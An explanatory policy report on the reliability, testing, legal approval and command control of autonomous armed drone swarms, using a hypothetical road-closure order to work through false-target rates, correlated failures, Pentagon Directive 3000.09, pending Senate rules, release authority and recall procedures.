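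The software can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive it. CSIS notes that fog, snow, darkness and dense streets all weaken recognition. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) explains that computer vision also tends to be "closed world", meaning that it is trained on certain types of object and is poor at making sense of others. Such software may miss a new type of object or assign it to the nearest category it has.

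The size of a training set is a poor guide to the range of conditions it covers. The South Korean firm Hanwha's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses software trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would last between four and nine hours if played as video, but selected still pictures could be far more varied than continuous film.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues add a language model to help search-and-rescue drones interpret unfamiliar objects. In one example, the missing cyclist was riding a red bike and the picture showed a damaged blue one. The model was asked twice whether the bike was relevant and gave opposite answers. Their design therefore adds checks on the model's output. A drone can ignore a clue, change its own search, get help from the swarm or leave the decision to a person. When an armed drone's identification is uncertain, only ignoring the clue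 or leaving the decision to a person is safe without further limits, because a closer look by a second drone can raise confidence without adding knowledge.

### How many flags are wrong

Suppose the swarm's software flags vehicles it judges to be armoured. In good conditions it flags 95 percent of armoured vehicles and only 2 percent of civilian ones. The number of wrong flags also depends on how many vehicles of each kind use the road.

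| | Good conditions | Under deception |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles flagged | 95% of 40 = 38 | 80% of 40 = 32 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 2% of 400 = 8 | 10% of 400 = 40 |
| All flags | 46 | 72 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 17% | 56% |

If the software correctly flags 38 armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of 400 civilian ones, about one flag in six is wrong. If decoys, bad weather or disguise mean that it catches only 80 percent of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 10 percent of the civilian ones, most of the flagged vehicles are civilian. To keep wrong flags to 5 percent of all flags while still catching 38 armoured vehicles, the software could flag only two of the 400 civilian vehicles, an error rate of half a percent.

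The share of wrong flags rises when the swarm succeeds. If the swarm deters most of the armour and only six armoured vehicles appear, the software in good conditions will correctly flag about six vehicles and still wrongly flag eight civilian ones. Nearly three in five flags are then wrong, although the software is as accurate as before.

The supervisor might not notice the change from good conditions to deception, because flags rise only from about eight an hour to twelve. To notice it, she would have to look at the flagged vehicles themselves. She can manage one every five minutes if that is her only task, and the high share of wrong flags is a strong reason to require her approval for each one.

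There appears to be no public figure for how often AI-guided drones in Ukraine pick the wrong object. Hit rates don't show this, because a drone that locks on to a tractor and destroys it counts as a hit. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. That figure leaves out mistakes. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Such a test can measure something like the 95 percent, but to measure the 2 percent the ministry would also have to put tractors, vans and ambulances on the range.

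Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of AI-powered weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

### Why the drones make the same mistake

Five drones watch each kilometre of the road, so the engineer might require three of them to agree before the swarm flags a vehicle. If each drone had an independent 2 percent chance of mistaking a tractor for armour, at least three would make that mistake for about one tractor in 13,000. With 400 civilian vehicles on the road in each mission, the commander could expect one wrong flag in about 32 missions.

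But the drones run the same software, trained on the same pictures. If the shape of a loaded trailer fools one, it will probably fool the other four. At worst, the vote changes nothing and the swarm still raises eight false flags per mission. The real error rate is somewhere between this worst case and one in 13,000, because drones at different angles see different things. Adding aircraft does not by itself justify claiming the lower rate.

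A single error could affect many of Ukraine's Hornet attack drones at once. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence firm Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them at targets they find. Brown says the system learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. That much footage should help the system recognise a Russian truck, but a gap in the training data would affect every Hornet.

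The errors also repeat over time, because the same software assesses a misjudged tractor in each of the road's twelve sections. Engineers can reduce the overlap in errors by giving some drones a differently trained model or a different sensor. A thermal camera, for example, can show whether a vehicle's engine has run recently, and a painted dummy would have trouble imitating that heat. These measures cost money and make the swarm harder to maintain, so buyers of cheap drones will be tempted to skip them.

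### When the swarm loses drones

A drone that loses contact with a neighbour cannot detect whether the neighbour has crashed or is only out of contact. Most swarms will close the gap either way. Commanders usually want this, but the checks that depended on the missing drones may weaken without anyone deciding that they should.

If air defences shoot down half of the 60 watchers, each kilometre has two or three left. A rule that requires three votes will then block force wherever only two remain, leaving part of the road open to armour. If the engineer wrote "a majority" instead, two votes are enough, and a single surviving drone is a majority by itself, so the villagers have less protection than the commander approved. She would want the swarm to report its losses and lock its weapons below a stated number of watchers, but the nine fields of her order include neither instruction.

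Jamming can also cut a swarm in two. Each half may count the other as destroyed and take over its work, so both send drones after the same vehicle. Wood and colleagues identify the behaviour of armed drones that lose touch with the swarm or its leader as a central concern. Under the road order, a drone that has lost both its group and its supervisor should lock its weapon at once, because it can no longer check what it sees with either.

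### When the order no longer fits

An order may be out of date even when every sensor is working, most seriously when the enemy surrenders. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reports that in a comparable operation in 2024 people steered the ground robots by remote control. Soldiers can surrender to a machine if someone is watching through its camera.

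They would have had no such chance in the unconfirmed Ukrainian test of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the ten drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026), says a distant pilot can still hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, and doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Designers can, however, program a drone to pause before striking.

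The road order protects a crew who stop and climb out, because their vehicle is no longer moving towards the bridge and the order forbids force against people on foot. A crew who drive slowly towards the brigade with a white sheet tied to the gun are not protected, because their vehicle still meets every condition for a permitted target. The commander would want the drones to hold off and call her. Engineers could train the software to treat white cloth, open hatches or a gun turned backwards as grounds for doubt, but soldiers will also surrender in ways the engineers did not anticipate.

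A ceasefire gives a camera even less to detect. If one begins at 10:30 and the link is down, the swarm would by default keep enforcing the closure until noon, against drivers who have heard that the fighting is over. If the swarm's authority lasts only ten minutes unless renewed, the commander can stop renewing it, and every drone will have locked its weapon by 10:40, including those she can't reach.

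A surge of refugees is easier to detect, because the drones can count vehicles. Suppose shelling elsewhere sends 800 civilian vehicles down the road instead of 400. At the same 2 percent error rate, the drones wrongly flag 16 of them instead of 8, and these errors make up 30 percent of all flags. Vehicles now pass every 26 seconds on average, so the ban on force near civilians blocks most attacks, and enemy armour can reach the bridge by driving among the refugees.

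That is the right result if the order's prohibitions always hold, and the law can separately require a force to suspend an attack. But it leaves the brigade exposed, so the swarm should report as soon as civilian traffic rises well above what the commander expected, while she still has time to send troops to the bridge or stop the crossing.

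## Testing and approving a swarm before it is used

Before 240 armed drones fly over a road with real traffic, someone other than their makers should ask for evidence that they will follow the order. Most of that evidence comes from tests. One failed test is enough to prove that a fault exists, but even a long run of successes shows only that any remaining fault is probably uncommon.

### What 300 clean trials show

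Suppose engineers cut the link to a drone 300 times, and every time it locks its weapon when its permission expires. The failure rate could still be 1 percent. If it were, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. The engineers can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent, but they can't claim anything much better. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

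A 1 percent failure rate may be tolerable for one drone, but a mission with 240 drones would average 2.4 failures. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 91 percent. For a 95 percent chance that every drone locks its weapon, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 4,700, and showing that would take about 14,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the first 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 percent, and the engineers would need roughly 170 more trials without a failure to bring it back to 1 percent.

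Failures in a swarm are often correlated because the drones share software. Suppose that in one mission in a hundred, a bad time signal prevents every drone from detecting that its permission has expired. The average is still 2.4 failures per mission, but all 240 drones stay armed in that one mission and there are no failures in the other 99. This fault might not appear in the 300 trials if the time signal was correct throughout.

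The same arithmetic applies to recognising vehicles. To keep wrong flags to 5 percent of all flags, the road-order swarm could wrongly flag only half a percent of civilian vehicles. To show that it meets this limit, testers would need to run it on about 600 civilian vehicles without one wrong flag. These would have to be different vehicles in different light, because repeated footage of the same vehicle would prove very little.

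The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the missions. An enemy looks for conditions in which the swarm fails, so the failure rate in battle may be far higher than the rate measured in ordinary conditions. Testers therefore need an opposing team that is free to use jamming, disguise and deception, and they should report the results of those trials separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

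### Why good drones can make a bad swarm

Some faults appear only when drones fly as a group. Suppose each drone climbs 20 metres when it loses its link, because height often restores a signal. A drone tested alone does this safely every time. But when a jammer cuts off the whole swarm, the 60 watchers all climb at once to the height where the 20 relay drones are flying.

Tests of single aircraft would also have missed the crash in Yao and colleagues' simulated delivery. Small groups are a poor guide to large ones. By September 2025, the Ukrainian-founded firm Swarmer had tested at most 25 drones together. That many drones make 300 pairs that could get in each other's way or crowd the network, while 240 drones make 28,680. Most of these pairs will never interact, but nobody can tell from testing the smaller group which ones will.

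Testing at full scale is slow because a mission by the whole swarm counts as only one trial of its group behaviour. By the rule of three, engineers would need 300 six-hour missions with no failure of the swarm as a whole to show that such failures occur in no more than 1 percent of missions. At one mission a day, that would take ten months.

The obvious solution is to test in simulation, where engineers can run 100,000 missions, remove half the drones in each and crash as many as they like. They can also use automated searches to look for the worst cases directly, as Yao's team did.

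A million simulated missions without a failure show only that the swarm rarely fails in the simulator. If the simulator does not model radio signals fading behind hills, more runs will not reveal what the drones do when real signals fade. Engineers who keep adjusting the swarm until it passes may also be fitting it to the simulator's mistakes.

A good way to check a simulator is to use it to predict the result of a live trial before flying the trial. If the simulator predicts that the swarm will close a gap in 20 seconds and the real drones take 90, testers should distrust its other results about gaps. Simulation is most useful for finding the cases most likely to go wrong, which testers then fly with real drones.

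### When an update needs a new test

Test results apply to the software version the engineers tested. If they update the swarm every week and fly one full mission a day, each version gets seven missions. Even if all seven succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 35 percent.

Engineers can reuse evidence from an earlier version only for the parts the update cannot affect. This is another reason to keep the weapon lock in small, separate code, because the 300 trials of the lock would then still count after engineers retrained the image recogniser.

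The American rules for such updates are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a system's first operational tests, testers must check that any change has not weakened critical safety features. They must also identify new "operating states", such as watching a road with the weapon locked. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new or altered state. If an update changes how the system moves between states, the whole system may need testing again. A drone with six states has up to 30 possible moves between them, and a seventh state adds up to 12 more.

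Some changes also require senior officials to approve the weapon again, including changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures that take it outside what they approved. The table below applies these rules to the road order.

| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New labels on the supervisor's screen | Check that trained operators still understand it |
| Retrained image recogniser | Repeat the civilian-vehicle trials and some group trials; new approval if the change is substantial |
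| "Three votes" becomes "a majority" | Repeat group trials with drones missing |
| Supply trucks become permitted targets | New trials, and probably new approval |
| The swarm moves from farmland to a city | New trials, and probably new approval |

Before a system is fielded, the directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but each correction makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete.

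### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase its glossary doesn't define. Before the revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the revision changed neither point. There is a case for the loose wording, since a missile interceptor with seconds to react can't be supervised in the same way as a swarm over a village road, but the wording gives reviewers no fixed standard.

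The directive sets no maximum failure rate either. Its standard is "sufficient confidence", and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials must therefore decide whether 2.4 expected failures per mission is acceptable.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

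In the first review, the officials check that the design lets the weapon complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or request input from its operator. A permission that expires after ten minutes would be one way to meet that rule. In the second review, they check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off. They also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its data, surroundings or use that could make it fail.

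Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and strike only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and strike only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

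If a person had to approve every attack on the road, the swarm would be semi-autonomous and exempt from the review. But the exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode, so a swarm that could also attack without approval would still need the review. The commander can't avoid this by naming "enemy armoured vehicles" as her selected target, because under the directive a selected target can be a particular formation of tanks but not a general class such as "tanks".

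The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broad because it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. A force could try to use it for an armed swarm by describing the swarm as an escort for its reconnaissance drones. Pentagon acquisition rules must require a programme to document why it is exempt, which at least gives others a written claim to challenge.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". As the directive is worded, the waiver covers the review and its checklist but not the separate rules on testing, human judgment and legal review. With a waiver, a swarm could go into use without the three officials seeing its test results.

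Outsiders can't judge how well the review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that a Pentagon official declined to confirm whether any had been reviewed since. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) described a defence bill that would make the Pentagon report approvals and deployments to lawmakers every year.

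### The revision due in September 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. That put the deadline around early September.

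There appears to be no public report of a new directive, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, and the changes became public only when Bloomberg reviewed the document. The 2023 directive is still the latest public version.

The targeting doctrine suggests what a revision might bring. It envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but provides none. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. For swarms, the most useful update would be to replace "acceptable levels" with a number, or at least a method for choosing one.

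### The Senate committee's framework

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that would write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it just by rewriting its own directive. The framework also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

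Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene in or end its use of force. They would also need adequate monitoring data and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. Manual control is hard to provide for a large swarm. According to U.S. Congress records, a related bill from Senator Mark Kelly calls for manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed". But nobody can fly 240 drones by hand through a jammed link, even with enough pilots, so a fail-safe for a jammed swarm has to work without a person, as an automatic weapon lock does.

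Kelly's bill also qualifies its requirements with "to the maximum extent practicable", and it requires supervision only "when appropriate given system design". If the final law kept those words, a manufacturer could build a drone with no radio and argue that supervision was not appropriate to its design.

The committee's framework would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. For the road order, each record might contain the picture, the recogniser's score and the rule that allowed the attack. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it would have to send the record to another drone first.

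A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* quotes the committee's summary, which calls the repository "centralized". Combining records from many units would allow stronger claims about reliability. If ten brigades each fly 30 missions without a failure, each brigade can claim only that its swarm fails less than about 10 percent of the time. Pooling the 300 missions lowers that limit to about 1 percent, provided that all ten brigades use the same software in similar conditions. The repository would also have to count missions without incidents to calculate a failure rate, because twelve failures could come from 50 missions or 50,000.

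The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill has some weaknesses that matter for swarms. Each approval lasts three years, during which a team that updates its software weekly would release about 156 versions, and any "substantially similar variant" is approved automatically. The bill also reduces the three reviewers to one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who must consult the vice chairman before fielding.

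The Coons–Reed bill also exempts some weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defense secretary would first have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify Congress's defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This standard is reasonable in principle, but the evidence would have to cover rare failures, which tests are worst at measuring.

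Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's bill essentially bans lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The strength of that ban depends on the meaning of this phrase, which the directive left undefined.

None of this was law by 17 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by an American law firm. The committee had approved its bill 18 to 9, but a motion to begin debate failed in the full Senate in July, 50 to 46. The House passed its own version that month, 216 to 212. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a compromise by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The framework could still return after that, because Democrats won the Senate in November and Reed is in line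 to chair the committee.

### A smaller test office and faster purchases

The committee would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. In mid-November the cut was still a proposal, because a stopgap law was holding funding at the previous year's levels.

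The cut would mainly reduce independent scrutiny, and would not necessarily mean two-thirds fewer trials. Under Directive 3000.09, the services run most tests of their own weapons, while the office sets standards and judges whether the largest programmes have met them. A service that has promised its commanders a swarm by spring has reasons to call 300 easy trials enough, and fewer people would be able to challenge it. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would help outsiders by making the office publish its testing standards, including reliability benchmarks.

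The Pentagon plans to base its buying on how well systems perform in practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, ahead of a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts.

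This rule has advantages because combat involves an enemy who is trying to defeat the swarm, which no test range can fully reproduce, so a system that works only in demonstrations should not last long.

Competitions also reward luck, however. Suppose ten equally poor systems each fail on 5 percent of flights, and each flies 50 times. There is a 55 percent chance that at least one will finish without a failure, and a buyer could easily mistake that system for the best. Combat results are incomplete, because hit counts like Ukraine's leave out targets struck by mistake.

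The directive applies to Project Agincourt. The directive's definition of "fielding" covers any operational use, including that of prototypes, and excludes only testing, exercises and experiments. An autonomous swarm used in combat to show that it works therefore needs senior approval first, unless it is exempt or has a waiver.

### How long to wait

The case for speed is strongest where the enemy changes quickly. If jamming and decoys change every few months, a two-year test programme will approve a swarm for conditions that no longer exist. Delay can also cause deaths, because without the swarm the brigade commander might close the road with artillery or mines, which cannot distinguish a tractor from a tank at all. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine states more broadly that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. A November memo was also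 meant to reform the long approval process for weapons that stop drones, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

But haste is riskier when thousands of drones share the same software. If the Pentagon buys 10,000 of them before anyone finds a fault in the target-recognition software, engineers can correct it with an update, but the drones may already have attacked people by mistake. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, has argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and his company fell out with the Pentagon over this.

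Approval is only one source of delay. The stopgap funding law generally prevents programmes planned for fiscal 2027 from starting. More places to test would help both sides of the argument, and the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central list of test facilities and new regional test centres.

For the road order, the commander could get useful evidence quickly by flying the swarm with its weapons locked. In a six-hour mission over about 400 civilian vehicles, a recogniser with a 2 percent error rate would wrongly flag about eight. One that met the half-percent target would wrongly flag about two, and would flag eight or more in only about one mission in a thousand. People checking the pictures afterwards could probably tell the two recognisers apart within a day.

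Unarmed flights can't show whether enemy crews will behave differently once they know the drones can attack, and the weapon lock needs its own trials. But these flights put nobody at risk of a mistaken attack, and they take place on the actual road, with its own tractors and weather. If they went well, the next step could be armed flights in which a person approves every attack. The case for letting this swarm attack without that approval is much weaker, because the evidence would have to cover rare errors, group failures and deception together, and even ten months of daily missions without a failure would not rule out a 1 percent failure rate.

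## Who may release a swarm, and within what limits

Pentagon approval lets a force take an armed swarm to war, but someone still has to decide when and where to launch it. Release authority is the power to order that launch and to permit the use of force within stated limits. An officer who orders an artillery strike chooses the target and the time, but one who releases an autonomous swarm may choose neither. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, regard this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. Something in the surroundings triggers each attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. She therefore has to use the limits she sets before launch to control much of what she would control by aiming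 another weapon.

### Who decides what

In the United States, orders for military operations run from the president through the defense secretary to a theatre commander, who directs the American forces in a region, and then to units such as brigades. No public American rule appears to specify which level of command may release a swarm. The table shows one way to divide the decisions for the road order.

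| Level | What it decides | In the road order |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | Whether swarms may attack at all in this war, and what they may never attack | Military vehicles only, and never within 20 kilometres of a neutral border |
| Theatre commander | Which units may release a swarm, how large and for how long | Brigades may release up to 300 drones for up to eight hours |
| Brigade commander | Whether to use one today, where, when and against what | 240 drones over the 12-kilometre road, 06:00 to 12:00, against armour moving towards the bridge |
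| Operator | Whether conditions still fit those limits | Renews the permission to attack, approves attacks, holds or recalls drones |

Each level may tighten the limits it receives but may not loosen them. The operator may close the section beside the clinic when a crowd gathers there, but he may not add supply trucks to the targets. The brigade commander may send 150 drones instead of 240, but not 400.

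If the theatre commander kept every decision for himself, the brigade would wait too long for answers. Suppose his headquarters takes 40 minutes to reply. Enemy armour needs about 18 minutes to drive the road, so it could arrive before permission to launch did. Under the division in the table, the brigade commander can extend a late crossing to 14:00 on her own authority. To extend it further, she would have to ask by 13:20 to get an answer in time.

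But she can't judge every risk from the riverbank, so some must be left to people who know about them. She may not know that negotiators have arranged a prisoner exchange on that road for ten o'clock, or that a neighbouring country has threatened to join the war if a drone crosses its border.

Several approvals can provide little control if each level assumes that another has checked the details. Boulanin and colleagues warn that dividing up the roles can weaken human power over a weapon instead of strengthening it. They also argue that decisions made during design or planning cannot replace judgement at the point of use. For example, a theatre commander who gave general approval for swarms days earlier may not know that there are now tractors on a road in the target area.

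A provision in the U.S. Senate committee's defence bill would make it easier to trace who decided on an attack. The Pentagon would have 48 hours after a lethal operation to identify the "target engagement authority", the person or office that could order the attack. Within seven days it would also have to report the strike criteria, the rules of engagement, the chain of command and the timing of each engagement. If the road-order swarm attacked 38 vehicles, the Pentagon would have to describe 38 engagements. If the only order listed for an attack was the one from dawn, the report would show that nobody had judged that attack individually.

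The same committee's framework would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reports, although it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. It sets no equally firm limit for conventional weapons.

### The limits for the road order

Boulanin and colleagues divide the limits into those on the weapon, those on its surroundings and those that depend on a human supervisor. The first five rows below list limits on the weapon.

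| Kind of limit | Entry for the road order |
|---|---|
| Target type | Enemy armoured fighting vehicles on the road, moving towards the bridge |
| Area | The road and a strip on each side, without the villages and the clinic grounds |
| Time | 06:00 to 12:00, in permissions of ten minutes |
| Effects | One small warhead per attack, and no more than three attacks per permission |
| Fail-safes | The weapon locks if the permission expires, the drone leaves the area or its sensors disagree |
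| Surroundings | Warnings to the villagers, barriers on side roads, friendly troops off the road |
| Supervision | A person approves each attack and can stop any drone |

The cap on attacks is new, because the commander's original order named the targets but not how many the swarm could attack before somebody looked again. About 40 armoured vehicles in six hours is one every nine minutes, so a cap of three attacks in ten minutes is enough for ordinary traffic. If the recogniser mistakes a convoy of ten tractors for armour, the cap limits the harm to three of them. The cap matters most if the commander ever lets the swarm attack without individual approval.

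The cap also limits attacks on real targets. If ten real tanks arrive together, the swarm may attack three and must then wait for new permission. That takes seconds over a working link, but under jamming the other seven drive on. A commander who feared a massed column more than attacking a convoy by mistake would set a higher cap, and she should have to record her reason.

Limits on the surroundings work well where a force can keep civilians out. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships to avoid it. Boulanin and colleagues list barriers, warning signs and voice warnings as the equivalents on land. They note that forces already restrict sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences in this way.

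Such measures are only partly effective on the road. The commander might lock the swarm's weapons for half an hour at a time so that villagers can drive through in convoy, but any pause long enough for a family to drive the whole road would also let through a tank moving at the same speed. Barriers on the side roads would at least stop tractors from driving onto the road during an attack.

Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of limits that suits every case. Users who can't control the surroundings need tighter limits on the weapon and closer supervision, and where an enemy can jam the link, they have to rely more on the limits on the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues argue that weapons aimed at people probably always need close human involvement, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Against equipment, a force might be able to operate without supervision in some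 narrow circumstances. Those circumstances don't include the road, because 400 civilian vehicles use it and every armoured vehicle has a crew inside.

### Calling a swarm back

A recall contains two orders. The first locks a drone's weapons as soon as the drone receives it. The second brings the drone home, which takes longer. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 12 minutes to return from the far end of the road to a base near the bridge. The lock should always go first, because a drone on its way home still passes over traffic.

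Under the hierarchical control suggested earlier, the stop order has to reach twelve group leaders. If each has a 95 percent chance of receiving a message, the chance that all twelve receive it is

> 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or little better than a coin toss. A second transmission raises the chance to about 97 percent, provided that the failures are independent. Jamming can block both transmissions to the same leader, which is why the expiring permission has to back up the recall. Nobody can recall a drone that carries no receiver, like some of the Russian V2Us.

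More people should be able to stop a swarm than to release it. A sergeant at the bridge may see a white flag that the operator's screen doesn't show, and he should be able to stop the swarm without first finding the brigade commander. A mistaken stop of five minutes does little harm, since armour needs 18 minutes to drive the road. The drones must check that the order comes from their own side, or an enemy with a captured radio could stop them. Only the brigade commander, or someone she has named, should be able to restart the swarm, and only after learning why it stopped.

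Officers may also disagree. If the operator stops the swarm but the theatre commander's staff want it to continue, the weapons should stay locked until someone with release authority takes responsibility for unlocking them. Designers have to build this rule into the software, because a system that obeys the latest message would let whoever sent it overrule the other side.

### Sharing the sky with friendly forces

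A brigade's swarm at a river crossing shares the air with helicopters, artillery fire, air defences and perhaps a neighbouring unit's swarm. Planners keep them apart by height, place and time. Crews of conventional aircraft file their routes beforehand, but planners can't file 240 routes for a swarm that reassigns its drones within seconds. The practical solution is to reserve a block of airspace, let the drones move freely inside it and keep everything else out.

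If the block reaches from the ground to 150 metres, shells can still pass over it. Without air resistance, a shell fired 20 kilometres at an angle of 45 degrees would peak at 5 kilometres and be below 150 metres only within about 150 metres of the gun and the target. Real shells fly a somewhat different path, but the danger is still close to the gun and the target. If the artillery has to fire on the seventh kilometre of the road, the five drones there must leave first.

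Medical helicopters are harder to accommodate because they fly low. A helicopter due at the clinic at 09:30 needs a lane through the block, and the drones have to stay out of that lane for some minutes before and after. The commander should know that this leaves a gap in the drones' coverage of the road during that time.

Two neighbouring swarms need a gap between their operating areas. If navigation errors can put any drone 100 metres from its estimated position, the gap should be at least 200 metres. Each swarm must also recognise the other as friendly, which can't be taken for granted when different companies supply them.

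The brigade's air defence crews face the heaviest traffic. With 80 drones on one-hour watches, 80 fly out and 80 return every hour, so one crosses the brigade's lines every 22 or 23 seconds. Crews with orders to shoot at unknown drones need a fixed corridor for the friendly ones and a signal that identifies them. Even a single returning aircraft can be mistaken for a threat. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet on its way back to base, killing both crew members, after the system had classed it as a missile.

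Friendly jamming needs a timetable as well. If another unit switches on a jammer, the swarm loses its link just as it would under enemy jamming. Boulanin and colleagues mention friendly forces among the things users may want to exclude from a weapon's area, but on a crowded battlefield those forces' jamming also affects when the weapon can work.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's revised doctrine on choosing targets covers how these decisions fit together across the armed forces. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting envisages a shift from people being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they monitor actions that AI initiates.

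Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the key changes were the AI chapter and a stronger emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

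Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The two promises differ in strength. The first depends on what counts as a critical decision. If releasing the road-order swarm counts but each later attack does not, a person could approve one launch at six o'clock and the statement would still be true. The second would rule out that arrangement, because the software would be selecting the targets. But it describes the department's current technology, while the new chapter is about the future, so the statement and the doctrine can both be accurate. A brigade commander cannot learn from either statement what she may delegate next year.

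Even individual approval can be a formality. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculations, an autonomous weapon could be "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. A record of how often operators refuse a proposed target would be better evidence of human control than the phrase "in the loop". The public can read only the 2018 edition of the doctrine, which is outdated.

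### A command to supply swarms or to fight with them

The United States mostly separates the organisations that prepare forces from those that use them in battle. The Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces. The eleven combatant commands each direct operations in a region or carry out a specialised task. Special Operations Command, one of the eleven, also trains special forces and buys their equipment, though regional commanders usually direct those forces in the field.

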